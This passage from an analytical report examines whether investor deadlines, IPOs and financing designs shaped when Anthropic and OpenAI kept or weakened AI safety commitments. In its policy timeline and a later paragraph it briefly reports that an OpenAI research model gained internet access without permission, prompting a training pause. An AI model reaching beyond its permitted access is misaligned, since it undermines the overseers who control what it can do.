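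Anthropic could still keep its promise, because its founders could outvote any shareholder who objected. But more money would be at stake than in a delay of an ordinary product. Even a founder with complete control might worry that waiting would leave Anthropic too weak to influence the rest of the industry.

### How a listing changes research

Public shareholders can affect a company without winning a vote, because a fall in the share price makes all shareholders poorer and makes it harder to pay staff in stock. There is little direct evidence on how this affects product safety, and the closest good evidence is about research.

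Bernstein (2015), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, compared companies that filed to list in the US and went ahead with companies that filed and then withdrew. Companies that withdraw may be weaker to begin with, which would bias a direct comparison, so Bernstein used the Nasdaq index's movement in the two months after each filing. More companies call off their listings when the whole market falls, but the fall has little to do with the quality of any one company's research. Market swings therefore make it partly a matter of chance which of two similar companies ends up public.

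The companies that listed filed about as many patents as before, but the new patents were less important. Later patents cited them roughly 40% less than one would otherwise expect. Some of the best inventors left after the listing, and those who stayed did less influential work. The companies partly made up for this by hiring new inventors and buying technology from outside.

Staff departures are the listing's most worrying result for a delay commitment, because a lab relies on its own researchers to find out whether a model is dangerous. Anthropic's staff could sell up to $26 billion of shares from the first day. Wealth makes it easier for employees to resign in protest if the company breaks a promise, but also to leave because they are tired or want to start something new. If many experienced safety researchers left, their replacements might take longer to spot a problem and find it harder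 to win an argument with management.

Bernstein also found that the decline was smaller where the chief executive chaired the board and so had a more secure job. This suggests that managers' fear of the market's reaction caused part of the decline. Anthropic's founders are better protected, because their votes let them ignore a bad quarter. They should be under less pressure than the head of a typical newly listed company to drop slow or uncertain work.

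The comparison is limited because the companies listed between 1985 and 2003, and a patent is very different from a decision to withhold a model. Less ambitious research could even make a lab safer if it delayed dangerous abilities. The study is good evidence that a listing changes what a company's researchers do and who stays, but only weak evidence that it would make a lab rush.

Early trading in Anthropic's shares also shows why a board should not read too much into the price. The shares opened at $111.50 on November 19 and closed below $89 the next day, a fall of about 20%. MarketWatch blamed the fall on the number of shares about to become available. If Anthropic had announced a delay on the same day, many people would probably have blamed the delay instead.

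### OpenAI's postponed listing

OpenAI has put off its listing until 2027, so its venture investors will depend on private share sales for longer. Delaying a model could still postpone their exit if OpenAI needs that model to attract buyers. Anthropic's investors no longer have that reason to object to a delay.

The postponement also has an advantage for safety. A lab about to list is in much the same position as one with a pending tender offer, because bad news could spoil a sale that many people are counting on. OpenAI has put off the period before its listing, though it will probably face it in 2027. It could shorten that period by finishing its most difficult safety reviews before it starts selling shares.

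OpenAI will publish less about itself than a listed company must. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" when it does not have to make much public. Anthropic's listing required it to disclose its share classes, its supplier contracts and much of how its trust works. Outsiders can now check whether it changes those arrangements, which they could not do reliably when it was private.

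The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit can halt a release directly, without first replacing anyone, while Anthropic's trust would have to work through the directors it elects. At OpenAI, an internal group assesses the risks, and Altman or someone he designates normally decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

The OpenAI committee's independence is also less secure than that of Anthropic's trustees because many directors of OpenAI's nonprofit sit on the company's board. Aprill said it was "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The nonprofit has tried to limit this problem by keeping the committee's chair off the company's board and, in September 2026, by adding the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano as a director who can observe the company's board but not vote on it.

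If OpenAI lists with its present structure, public shareholders won't be able to replace its directors, because only the nonprofit can appoint and remove them. They will have even less say than Anthropic's public shareholders, who can decide three board seats if the founders disagree with each other.

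## Whether investor deadlines explain when promises were kept or weakened

The full sequence of decisions since 2023 gives much less support to the idea that investors' deadlines determine when a lab can be careful than two of Anthropic's decisions might suggest on their own. The company dropped its firmest promise to pause in the same month as a $30 billion funding round. Nine months later, eleven days after its shares began trading, it announced that it was postponing the training of its next model.

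### Safety decisions and financing since 2023

Anthropic published its first delay commitment in September 2023 and has revised the policy containing it eight times. A changelog at the end of the policy lists the date and purpose of each revision. The table pairs the main changes, and the labs' other big safety decisions, with the large investment or share sale closest in time.

| Date | Decision | Stated reason | Closest financing event |
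|---|---|---|---|
| September 19, 2023 | Anthropic promises to pause if its protections are inadequate | Protections should keep up with abilities | Amazon agrees to invest up to $4 billion, September 25 |
| October 15, 2024 | Anthropic allows six months between full evaluations instead of three | Frequent tests were crowding out better ones | Amazon agrees to invest another $4 billion, November |
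| March 31, 2025 | Anthropic adds new danger thresholds but drops a promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Abilities do not arrive in neat levels | $3.5 billion round, March |
| April 15, 2025 | OpenAI allows itself to relax safeguards if a rival releases a risky system | A rival's release can change the overall risk | SoftBank agreement, March 31 |
| May 14, 2025 | Anthropic excludes more insiders from its standard for preventing model theft | The threat did not justify the protection | $3.5 billion round, March |
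| February 24, 2026 | Anthropic drops its unconditional promise to pause | One lab cannot make the industry safe | $30 billion round, February |
| April 2026 | Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations | The model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws | Amazon investment, April |
| April 29, 2026 | Anthropic lets its trust request outside reviews of risk reports | None given | Amazon investment, April |
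| July 8, 2026 | Anthropic narrows its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | To capture the start of dramatic self-improvement | Draft listing papers, June 1 |
| August 2026 | OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning for two weeks | It was rewriting its safety rules | $7 billion staff buyback, August |
| September 20 to October 1, 2026 | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access | $7 billion staff buyback, August |
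| November 30, 2026 | Anthropic delays its next training run by at least six weeks | Better security and alignment | Listing, November 19 |

The labs don't mention investors in their stated reasons, but a lab that had given in to an investor would be unlikely to say so. Some of the changes have an obvious explanation unrelated to funding. Anthropic loosened its theft standard in May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. The launch is a more likely cause than a funding round two months earlier.

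In April 2025, OpenAI changed its Preparedness Framework so that it could lower its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the overall risk had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

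Fifteen days earlier, SoftBank had agreed to invest in OpenAI on the condition that OpenAI remove its profit caps. The new clause did nothing to meet that condition. SoftBank's published terms didn't require faster releases, though the company may well have welcomed them.

Anthropic's revision of February 2026 was much more important. The earlier policy had promised to reduce the risk from Anthropic's own models to an acceptable level whatever other labs did. The new one firmly promises a delay only in situations that depend on what rivals are doing. Anthropic argues that if careful labs stopped while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It concedes that this had not yet happened, and no reckless rival had forced it to act that month, so its stated reason explains the content of the revision better than the timing.

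Venture investors had one formal way to influence the change. The board must approve revisions to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and in February the investors still had a seat on it, held by Yasmin Razavi of Spark Capital. Nobody outside the company knows how she voted, and one director could not have approved the change alone.

The later revisions strengthened some commitments and weakened others. In April Anthropic added that it might pause even when the policy did not require it to, and then gave the trust power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. The July revision requires Anthropic to disclose when it cuts something from a public risk report. But Anthropic no longer has to show the complete report to all staff with ordinary clearance, only to at least 200 people in a company of more than 5,000. Anthropic explained that some of the information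 had become too sensitive to share widely.

The July revision also narrowed an important threshold. Anthropic no longer counts it as crossed if AI tools are speeding up research but other obstacles keep overall progress steady. The change did not clear away an awkward safety problem before Anthropic sold shares, though the timing might suggest that was the aim, since Anthropic had confidentially submitted its draft listing papers five weeks earlier. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that on November 2 Anthropic warned buyers it might "imminently meet" even the narrower definition. Before the shares went on sale, Anthropic confirmed that it met the definition.

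A lab trying to hide bad news from investors would not have done that. But securities law requires a company to disclose important facts to buyers, and some buyers may have seen faster research as good news.

Anthropic did not rewrite the policy around the time of the listing. Anthropic (2026) still described the July version as current on December 2. The company had also met one of its public safety goals almost three months early. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that by October 6 it had built an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards. Anthropic calls such goals public targets, not hard commitments.

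### How much a coincidence proves

Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* pairs the original promise with Anthropic's 2023 valuation of about $4 billion and argues that the company removed its only real brake in 2026. The title suggests that it did so because the promise had become too expensive. That is plausible, but the dates can't establish it, because a lab that constantly raises money will nearly always have a financing event close to any decision.

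If a lab has five such events a year, spread evenly, and any policy change within 30 days before or after an event counts as close, the five 61-day windows cover 305 days of the year. A policy change on a random day would then have an 84% chance of looking suspicious.

Anthropic had six funding or listing events in 2026: funding rounds in February and May, Amazon's investment in April, the draft listing papers in June, the public filing in October and the share sale in November. Four of its five policy revisions that year fell within 30 days of one of these events, about as many as chance alone would produce.

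The same figures show that a change's timing near a financing event is weak evidence that investors caused it. Someone might start out 20% confident that investors caused a particular change. Even if all investor-caused changes fell within 30 days of a financing event, compared with 84% of other changes, finding this change in that window should raise their confidence only to about 23%.

Matching dates can be misleading evidence of cause. In March 2025, Anthropic revised its policy on the same day that SoftBank agreed to invest in OpenAI. Nobody would claim that one caused the other, but if SoftBank had been investing in Anthropic, the timing would have looked like strong evidence that the investment influenced the revision.

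Dates are more useful for ruling causes out. A contract signed in April cannot explain a decision made in February unless the lab already expected to sign it. If deadlines caused the changes, a lab might also loosen its policy before each deadline and tighten it afterward. Anthropic did not restore its unconditional promise after the February round closed or after it listed.

As a lab becomes more valuable, its owners have more to lose from a pause, whether or not they must sell by a certain date. These higher stakes could explain the loss of the promise between 2023 and February 2026. They explain the following nine months less well, because Anthropic's value roughly tripled, yet it left its delay commitments unchanged after July and then chose to delay a model.

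### Whether any fund was close to its end date

Venture firms rarely publish which fund holds which shares, so outsiders can't give exact end dates, but typical terms allow a rough estimate. Funds usually make their new investments in their first five years, so a fund that first bought shares in 2023 probably began no earlier than 2018. If it had a ten-year term, it would end no earlier than 2028, or 2030 with two one-year extensions.

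| Investment | Venture investor | Earliest likely end | With two extensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2019 | Khosla Ventures | 2024 | 2026 |
| OpenAI, 2021 | Sequoia | 2026 | 2028 |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Spark Capital | 2028 | 2030 |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Thrive Capital | 2029 | 2031 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Lightspeed | 2030 | 2032 |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia | 2031 | 2033 |

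The investors in the last row led Anthropic's $65 billion round (Rhodes, *Anthropic confidentially files S-1 with SEC*). All these end dates are the earliest likely ones, and many of the funds were probably younger when they invested. Adekoya (2025), a review of how four venture firms affect AI safety, mentions a $6 billion growth fund that Andreessen Horowitz launched in 2025 with a ten-year life, which would run until 2035.

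The funds of Anthropic's main venture backers therefore probably had at least two years left when the company dropped its promise in February 2026, so an expiring fund is a poor explanation for the most important change in the table.

OpenAI's first venture investor is the most likely to have had an expiring fund, which could have passed its tenth year by April 2025. But OpenAI's capped terms gave that investor no date on which it could demand money. Because other investors were eager to buy OpenAI shares, a fund that needed cash would have done better to look for a buyer than to lobby for weaker safeguards.

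OpenAI's pauses fit the theory even less well. By August 2026, its investors from 2019 and 2021 could have been close to the end of their terms, and the company had yet to go public. If those deadlines governed its decisions, OpenAI should have been especially reluctant to stop training, yet it stopped twice in six weeks. The pauses were short, though, so they do not show how it would handle a year-long delay.

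A general partner's next fundraising is a more urgent deadline than the end of a fund, but harder for outsiders to see. Anthropic's February round had just given earlier investors a higher valuation to show their limited partners. Those investors would have disliked bad news that threatened the valuation, but they did not need a new model that month to show that their investment had done well.

### What investors have written

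Microsoft is by far the best-documented investor, because Elon Musk's lawsuit made its executives' emails and messages public. In those documents and SoftBank's published terms, investors seek revenue and an end to the profit caps, but never ask to shorten a safety test.

Other evidence comes from people's accounts of conversations, such as Mira Murati's testimony about OpenAI's $100 million revenue target and press reports of Thrive's warning during the 2023 board crisis. These accounts can be accurate, but they depend on memory and often reach the public through someone who has taken a side in a dispute. Murati was also describing what Altman said about Microsoft, not a message from Microsoft.

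Statements written for publicity need even more caution. GIC, the Singaporean sovereign fund that led Anthropic's $30 billion round, praised the company's "thoughtful approach to AI development" and wrote that Anthropic was setting a new standard for "safety, performance, and scale". Anthropic decided to drop its promise within a month of that round. GIC's praise shows that an investor saw safety as a selling point, but not whether it wanted Anthropic to keep the promise.

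Adekoya notes that Marc Andreessen has criticized AI safety regulation as a "negative, risk-aversion frame" and that his firm helped set up a political group to oppose restrictive AI laws. Adekoya concludes that profit often outweighs voluntary safety measures, but acknowledges inferring this from public statements and lobbying, not internal data. This evidence doesn't show whether investors pressed labs to release models early, since an investor can oppose a law without doing so.

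The same review contains a counterexample. Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia backed Safe Superintelligence, which raised $1 billion and announced at its founding that its first product would be a safe superintelligence. That plan offers no early revenue or obvious exit date. These firms can evidently tolerate a long wait if the possible reward is large enough and they know about the wait before they invest.

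Investment analysts have been more direct about the cost of safety. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* lists slower deployments, lawsuits and lost trust among the ways AI safety problems could hurt investors. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests that some investors might value Anthropic less because it is a public benefit corporation. Neither article makes a demand, but a company about to sell shares would notice such comments.

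A valuation can also imply an unwritten timetable. PitchBook (2026) calculated that Anthropic's $965 billion valuation in May made sense only if its revenue reached $345–450 billion in 2030. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion, or $68 billion annualized, so reaching that range would take growth of roughly 50–60% every year. An investor who paid that price could accept a delay of a few weeks but would worry about one that stopped growth for a year.

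There is little public evidence about venture funds because their letters to limited partners and messages to labs are normally confidential. Anthropic has also not been through a lawsuit like Musk's against OpenAI, so a fund could have asked it for a faster release without the public learning of it. The lack of a published letter is therefore weak evidence that investors did not pressure Anthropic, but stronger evidence in OpenAI's case, since Musk's lawyers would have wanted to find one.

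### Competition and government pressure

Competition explains the wording of the two main retreats from safety commitments better than investor deadlines do, because both make a lab's safeguards depend on what its rivals do. A lab under pressure from a fund's end date would have no reason to add that condition. It might instead want fewer tests or a higher threshold for danger.

But a lab could also use competition as a respectable excuse, and investor pressure is hard to separate from competition when an investor fears that another lab will take its company's customers. Dario Amodei wrote that leading US labs are rarely more than a few months apart, as ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports, so a lab that waits six weeks gives up much of any lead.

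Anthropic's weaker policy came much closer in time to government pressure than to any fund's end date. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic days to drop its limits on military use of Claude or lose a $200 million contract. He also threatened to label the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic published the policy within days of that ultimatum.

The dispute and the revision concerned different things, which is evidence against a connection between them. Hegseth wanted fewer limits on how the military could use existing models, whereas the revision removed a promise to stop developing new ones. Anthropic refused the demand, and the dispute was still unresolved in June, according to Axios. The contract was worth less than 2% of the $14 billion that Anthropic was then earning a year, though the supply chain label could have cost it much more.

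Governments can also force a delay. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a blog post from June 2026, reports that the federal government ordered Anthropic to suspend its two most powerful models on June 12. That was 11 days after Anthropic submitted its draft listing papers, when its investors would have wanted good news. The post distinguishes the order from a proper safety pause, which would apply before a release and follow a rule the lab had already accepted. If the post is right about the order, the suspension isn't evidence of whether Anthropic keeps its own promises, because the government imposed it.

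### Employees' wealth

Staff had an unusually direct financial interest in February 2026, because Anthropic was planning the employee share sale at a valuation of at least $350 billion. Bad news about training could have lowered the price or driven buyers away. If money influenced the policy change, the influence more likely came from staff who expected to sell within months than from a venture fund that could wait until 2028.

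There is no direct evidence that investor deadlines influenced when promises were kept or weakened. Employees also disagree with each other. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned in September over safety concerns and spoke at a protest outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of the listing. Former employees told Fortune that the company had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*). Rapid hiring could weaken that culture even if nobody owned shares.

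Staff wealth also does little to explain the timing of later decisions. Anthropic gave its trust more power over risk reports in April, shortly before a funding round that more than doubled the value of employees' shares. It announced its training delay in November, when many employees had only just become free to sell them.

### Fixed computing bills

A lab that has promised to pay for computing power faces deadlines regardless of what its investors want. Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations, which run to 2045 and are nearly all for computing, totaled $895.4 billion in its November 2 filing and $900.9 billion eight days later. Of the later total, $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

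Those sums are large even for Anthropic. Four quarters like the third quarter of 2026 would bring in $67.8 billion, slightly less than the first year's bills. The bills then average about $117 billion a year from October 2027 through 2030. Anthropic therefore has to keep growing or raising money.

Anthropic has committed to spending billions on compute, but its customers can leave at any time (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). If Anthropic held back a model for a year and customers moved to a rival with a better one, it would lose revenue and still owe those payments. This makes competition more dangerous for a lab with fixed costs than for one that can quickly cut its spending.

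Several things reduce the pressure. Anthropic had nearly $250 billion after its listing, enough to pay bills at the first year's rate for about three and a half years without any revenue. It can use its rented computers to serve existing models or test new ones while delaying a training run. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026), $213.8 billion of that total is conditional or comes with a right to terminate.

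Termination rights can greatly reduce what a contract commits a company to. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side can leave with 90 days' notice, according to InterCapital, an investment site. The payments could total up to $45 billion, but Anthropic would owe only about $3.75 billion after giving notice.

The biggest bills also came too late to easily explain the February revision. InterCapital dates Anthropic's huge agreements with Amazon and with Google and Broadcom to April, and the SpaceX contract became public in May. Anthropic may have been negotiating some of these deals in February. But by November its spending commitments were higher than ever, and it still delayed a model.

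OpenAI's spending commitments are of a similar size. In November 2025, Altman put them at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, an average of $175 billion a year. OpenAI still paused training in August and September 2026. Neither pause lasted more than about two weeks, so these cases show at most that a company with fixed bills can delay training briefly.

### Why suppliers keep a different timetable

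Amazon and Google both supply Anthropic and own shares in it. A venture fund has to wait for an exit, but a supplier gets paid throughout its contract, before and after any listing.

In April 2026 Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. If Anthropic has to pay for the capacity it reserves, Amazon earns the same whether its computers are running safety tests or training a new model. A six-week delay for testing would therefore cost Amazon little or nothing. Amazon would lose money only if the delay lasted so long that Anthropic needed fewer computers or could not pay.

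A supplier can still set deadlines for the lab. As part of the April deal, Amazon provided Anthropic with $5 billion in new equity upfront and promised up to $20 billion more, depending on milestones. If a delay made Anthropic miss one, the pressure would come from that contract, even though Amazon has no date by which it must sell its stake.

Suppliers don't all want the same pace of releases, either. Google expects about $121.3 billion from its cloud contract with Anthropic, so it gains when Anthropic grows. But it also sells its own Gemini models, and could win customers for them if Anthropic released nothing new for a year. A venture fund with no stake in a rival lab would have no similar gain to offset the delay.

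### Delays made while investors were waiting

Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview before most of its venture investors could easily sell their shares. When the policy critic Nathan Calvin accused Anthropic of weakening its commitments, Amodei replied with a list of safety choices that had cost the company money, including the delay of Mythos. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that these choices were expensive but thinks other considerations compelled Anthropic to make several of them.

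Investors do not seem to have minded much when Anthropic restricted Mythos. In May, a month after the restriction, the company raised $65 billion at a far higher valuation than in February. Augment reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue had grown from $14 billion to $47 billion between the two rounds. The company might have earned even more by selling Mythos to everyone, but a lab growing that fast could restrict one model without endangering its investors' exits.

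OpenAI's September pause is a weaker test of investors' patience because it followed a security failure. Even an impatient shareholder might want a lab to pause after a model accessed the internet without permission, since a bigger accident could ruin the company.

Anthropic's November delay had no such trigger. Amodei wrote that no incident had caused it and that Anthropic wanted to "hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, would start in January instead of November, or later if Anthropic was not satisfied with its progress. The company also stopped general release of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). More than 100 staff were moving to safety and security work.

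Anthropic's written policy did not clearly require any of this. Its firm promises to delay apply when it has a clear lead or when every rival at the same level has strong protections, and neither condition obviously held. The company chose to pause, as its policy allowed. That shows its leaders were willing to wait in November, but outsiders cannot treat a voluntary delay as a commitment to wait next time.

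The announcement came two weeks before most venture investors could first sell shares, which was a bad time to risk a fall in the price. But investors who were about to sell had no reason to object, because Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day and closed at $106.45, according to ABC News. The gain added about $195 billion to the company's value.

Several things could have moved the shares, so their movement doesn't show that the market rewarded caution. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that rumors had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, though the company had not confirmed them. Amodei's essay also asked Congress to slow down the whole industry, which could protect Anthropic's position.

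Shareholders may also have known about the delay already. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had put off pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month to guard against theft, and warned that such measures could hurt its growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). That pause may have been the start of the same delay. Either way, Anthropic acknowledged that safety work could slow it down before it raised money from the public.

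Money may still have made the decision easier. Anthropic had just raised about $117 billion after fees from its public offering and its separate sale of stock to technology companies, so it could afford to wait, and its founders no longer needed a successful share sale. Outside pressure on the company was also growing. A coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety had declared days before the listing that Anthropic was not a safe lab, and several prominent researchers had broken with the company. If Anthropic wanted to win back those critics, or to persuade Congress that a slowdown was possible, that would explain the timing at least as well as its investors no longer having to wait for an exit.

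## Financing designs compared by how well they protect a delay

Anthropic was in a good position to delay its next model in November 2026. Its leaders wanted to wait, its founders controlled the votes, and it had nearly $250 billion. A lab's financing design matters more when the chief executive wants to release a model, or when the money is running out. Four questions test how well a design would protect a delay then:

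1. Who can order a delay?
2. Who can overrule or replace the people who order it?
3. Can the lab pay its bills while it waits?
4. Who can enforce the promise in court?

Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, proposes a similar check for boards. Someone needs the authority to pause, the company needs the money to sustain a pause, and managers who bypass the rules should face consequences. Sharma also wants anyone who overrides a pause, including the chief executive, to record the reasons before the model is released.

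A financing design can do well on one test and badly on another. In November 2023, for example, OpenAI's directors had full legal authority over the company, but they could not keep their seats once investors and most of the staff turned against them.

### Taking votes away from investors

Non-voting stock is the simplest protection. For example, it keeps Amazon and Google from using their large stakes in Anthropic to replace directors who delay a model.

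Non-voting stock can let a lab raise money without weakening whoever controls it. Suppose founders hold 51% of the votes and the lab issues 20% more shares. Voting shares would reduce the founders' portion to 42.5%, while non-voting shares would leave it at 51%. However, investors without votes can still refuse to put in more money, and non-voting stock doesn't make the remaining voters cautious.

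Founder super-votes go further. Thinking Machines, a lab led by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, is an extreme example. *The new extreme in 'founder friendly' deals* (Garfinkle, 2025) describes reported terms for a $2 billion funding round that would value the seven-month-old company at $10 billion. Murati's board vote would equal all the other directors' votes combined, plus one, so with four other directors she would have five of the nine votes.

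The founding team's shares would also carry 100 times the votes of ordinary shares. At that ratio, founders who owned 1% of the stock would have slightly more than half the votes. Thinking Machines declined to comment on the terms, which were still under negotiation.

Under those terms, Murati could order a delay on her own, and no investor on the board could overrule her. She could also release a model that every other director thought too dangerous. Nnamdi Okike, a venture investor, told Garfinkle that such a vote defeats the main purpose of a board, which is to oversee major decisions. He expected few investors to agree to that kind of vote.

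Another investor, Don Butler, explained that some might because they could assume a large technology company would pay at least $1 billion or $2 billion to hire the team, enough for their liquidation preference to return their money. Something close to this happened at Inflection and Adept, whose researchers went to work under the buyers' safety policies. If investors are relying on such a deal, the founder's control may protect a safety promise only until the deal happens.

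Founder control may also be weakest when a lab most needs it. Garfinkle notes that if a company performs poorly, investors in later rounds will ask for more ordinary terms. A founder who held back a model for a year, lost customers and then needed to raise money might have to give up the votes that made the delay possible.

### Giving a trust or a foundation the last word

A trust that elects directors can protect a delay from investors without relying entirely on the founder. According to Anthropic, its Long-Term Benefit Trust can give leaders a reason to check future models for catastrophic risks instead of putting speed to market first. But the trust normally has to act through the directors it elects.

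Outside shareholders would find it very hard to enforce the trust's rules. Sharma reports that under the trust agreement, they can sue only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year, and must stay above 10% until the case ends. The calculation excludes the founders' special voting share and any shares that trustees own. If it covers all 7.73 billion Class A shares, 10% would be about 773 million shares, worth $64 billion at Anthropic's listing price.

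The trustees, the company and the founders' joint company can each enforce the agreement. A pension fund that thought Anthropic was ignoring the trust would therefore probably have to persuade one of them to act. If the founders themselves were ignoring it, only the trustees would be likely to sue.

OpenAI's directors must consider only its mission when they make safety and security decisions. This duty is more enforceable, because two state attorneys general can act if directors weigh investors' losses in such a decision. It also gives a director who wants to delay a model a clearer legal position than one who has to balance safety against profit. But the duty doesn't cover other decisions, and the terms don't fully define which ones count as safety and security decisions.

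Anthropic's trustees are more independent than OpenAI's nonprofit board, but the directors they elect have to balance safety against stockholders' interests, whereas OpenAI has a mission-only duty. A lab could combine an independent trust with that duty, though neither company has.

The law professor Jesse Fried and the doctoral researcher Idan Reiter are skeptical of any guardian who can override investors for the sake of a mission. Fortune (2026), summarizing their paper *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, counts only three for-profit companies that have ever had one. The arrangement failed spectacularly at the first, apparently Ben & Jerry's, given the paper's title. It had already broken down once at the second, evidently OpenAI, and the third, evidently Anthropic, was about to go public. Fried argues that OpenAI's 2025 restructuring did not solve the underlying problem.

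Three companies are too few to give a reliable failure rate, and an ice cream maker has little in common with an AI lab. But owners have a strong reason to look for a way around a guardian who can cost them billions of dollars. That reason gets stronger as the lab becomes more valuable.

### Evidence from foundation-owned companies

Foundations have controlled ordinary companies for much longer, especially in northern Europe. Bosch and Rolex are well-known examples. In the usual arrangement, a founder permanently gives a company to a nonprofit foundation whose main goal is to preserve it. No owner can then demand dividends or profit from selling the shares.

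*Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared 394 foundation-owned companies in Denmark with about 50,000 others from 2003 to 2012.

| Measure | Foundation-owned | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Closed or absorbed by another company during the study | 1.5% | 2.8% |
| Share of assets paid for with owners' money instead of debt | 52% | 42% |
| Estimated chance of surviving more than 40 years | 30% | 10% |
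| Of those alive at age 30, share gone by age 60 | 30% | 80% |
| Score on an index of long-term behavior, from 0 to 1 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

The low debt is probably the most relevant result for a lab that wants to delay, because a company with less debt has fewer payments to make during a bad year. The gap in debt remained after the researchers adjusted for company size, profits and industry. The difference in long-term behavior was statistically significant but very small.

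Family-owned companies did nearly as well as foundation-owned companies on some measures. They were not significantly more likely to close, and the gap in owners' money shrank from 11 percentage points to 6 after similar adjustments. Much of the benefit may therefore come from having any committed long-term owner.

A foundation can keep a company for the long term and still be impatient with its managers. Foundation-owned companies generally lost fewer managers each year, but in the full sample a loss-making year cancelled that advantage. The effect was not statistically significant among large companies. A chief executive whose safety delay caused a loss might still have reason to worry about losing the job, even if the foundation had no plans to sell.

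The survival figures have an important selection problem. A founder often sets up a foundation when the company is about 30 years old, so companies that failed young never could become foundation-owned. Thomsen and colleagues looked separately at companies that had already reached 30, and the gap in survival was still large.

The researchers could not rule out that patient founders are more likely to choose foundations, in which case the foundation would reflect patience rather than cause it. Denmark may also suit the arrangement unusually well because it has high taxes on private wealth and little corruption. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* reached a similar conclusion from a wider range of countries. The 2023 review found that foundation ownership can be financially sustainable but needs good governance, which "cannot be taken for granted".

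According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Foundation Ownership Affects Creditor Governance* (2024), listed companies controlled by foundations get better loan terms than those controlled by families or institutional investors. Cheaper loans would help a lab through a delay. But banks may offer these terms because foundation-controlled companies tend to be cautious and have little debt, and a lab with enormous computing bills would not get the same terms just by having a foundation in charge.

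The hardest problem for an AI lab is financing growth. Thomsen and colleagues think foundation ownership suits companies that can pay for much of their own expansion, because a foundation does not want to dilute its stake. OpenAI's Foundation avoids this problem because it controls the board with only about a quarter of the stock. That lets OpenAI raise far more money, but most of the company belongs to investors who expect a return, so the Danish results may not apply to it.

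The results also concern company survival, which is only part of safety. An owner who wants a company to last a century has a strong reason to avoid an accident that would destroy it, but less reason to prevent harm that falls mainly on other people, unless the foundation's purpose includes protecting them.

### Evergreen funds and return caps

A lab can also look for investors who do not need to exit by a certain date. *Drawdown or Permanent Capital?* (Paggio, 2026) compares traditional ten-year venture funds with evergreen funds and investment companies with no end date, and finds that ten-year funds are often too short for technologies that are slow to develop. Evergreen funds and similar vehicles have been growing about twice as fast as traditional funds and hold around a third of all private capital, although most of that is not venture capital.

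An evergreen fund can still need cash suddenly, because it usually lets its investors withdraw money at intervals. Suppose a fund holds $900 million in shares, mostly in one lab, and $100 million in cash. The lab announces a year-long delay, and worried investors ask for $150 million back. The fund must quickly sell $50 million of shares or limit withdrawals. The delay itself creates this deadline, whereas a ten-year fund's end date is set years in advance.

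A listed investment company avoids this problem because its shareholders can get cash by selling their shares to someone else, though they may get a poor price. Paggio models a company whose shares trade 40% below the value of its investments, a discount taken from the London-listed firm Molten Ventures.

The first American venture capital firm, American Research and Development, had a related problem with impatient investors, even though it had no fixed end date. The firm, founded in 1946, was a listed fund, and brokers sold its shares to elderly people who needed a regular income. When profits were slow to arrive, its head, Georges Doriot, had to spend a lot of time dealing with their complaints.

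Most limited partners still seem to prefer ordinary funds because they want cash back periodically, according to Paggio. Paggio relied partly on interviews with fund managers in Italy, so the finding may not apply to the large American institutions that back AI labs. Barrot's much larger study of North American funds gives better evidence that removing the end date matters.

Evergreen funds and return caps at best make investors less likely to oppose a delay. They don't give anyone the power to order one, and a lab can later remove its caps, as OpenAI did in 2025.

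### Suing a public benefit corporation

Delaware's rules make it hard to enforce a public benefit corporation's duty to the public. Stockholders of an unlisted lab can sue only if they own at least 2% of its stock between them. At OpenAI's $852 billion valuation in its 2026 funding round, they would have needed about $17 billion of stock. At a listed company, $2 million worth is enough.

A group of wealthy people worried about AI safety could easily buy that much Anthropic stock. But to sue on the company's behalf, they would generally need to have owned shares when the board made the decision they were challenging. They would also have to overcome the law's protection for informed and disinterested directors, which applies to decisions to release a model as well as decisions to delay one.

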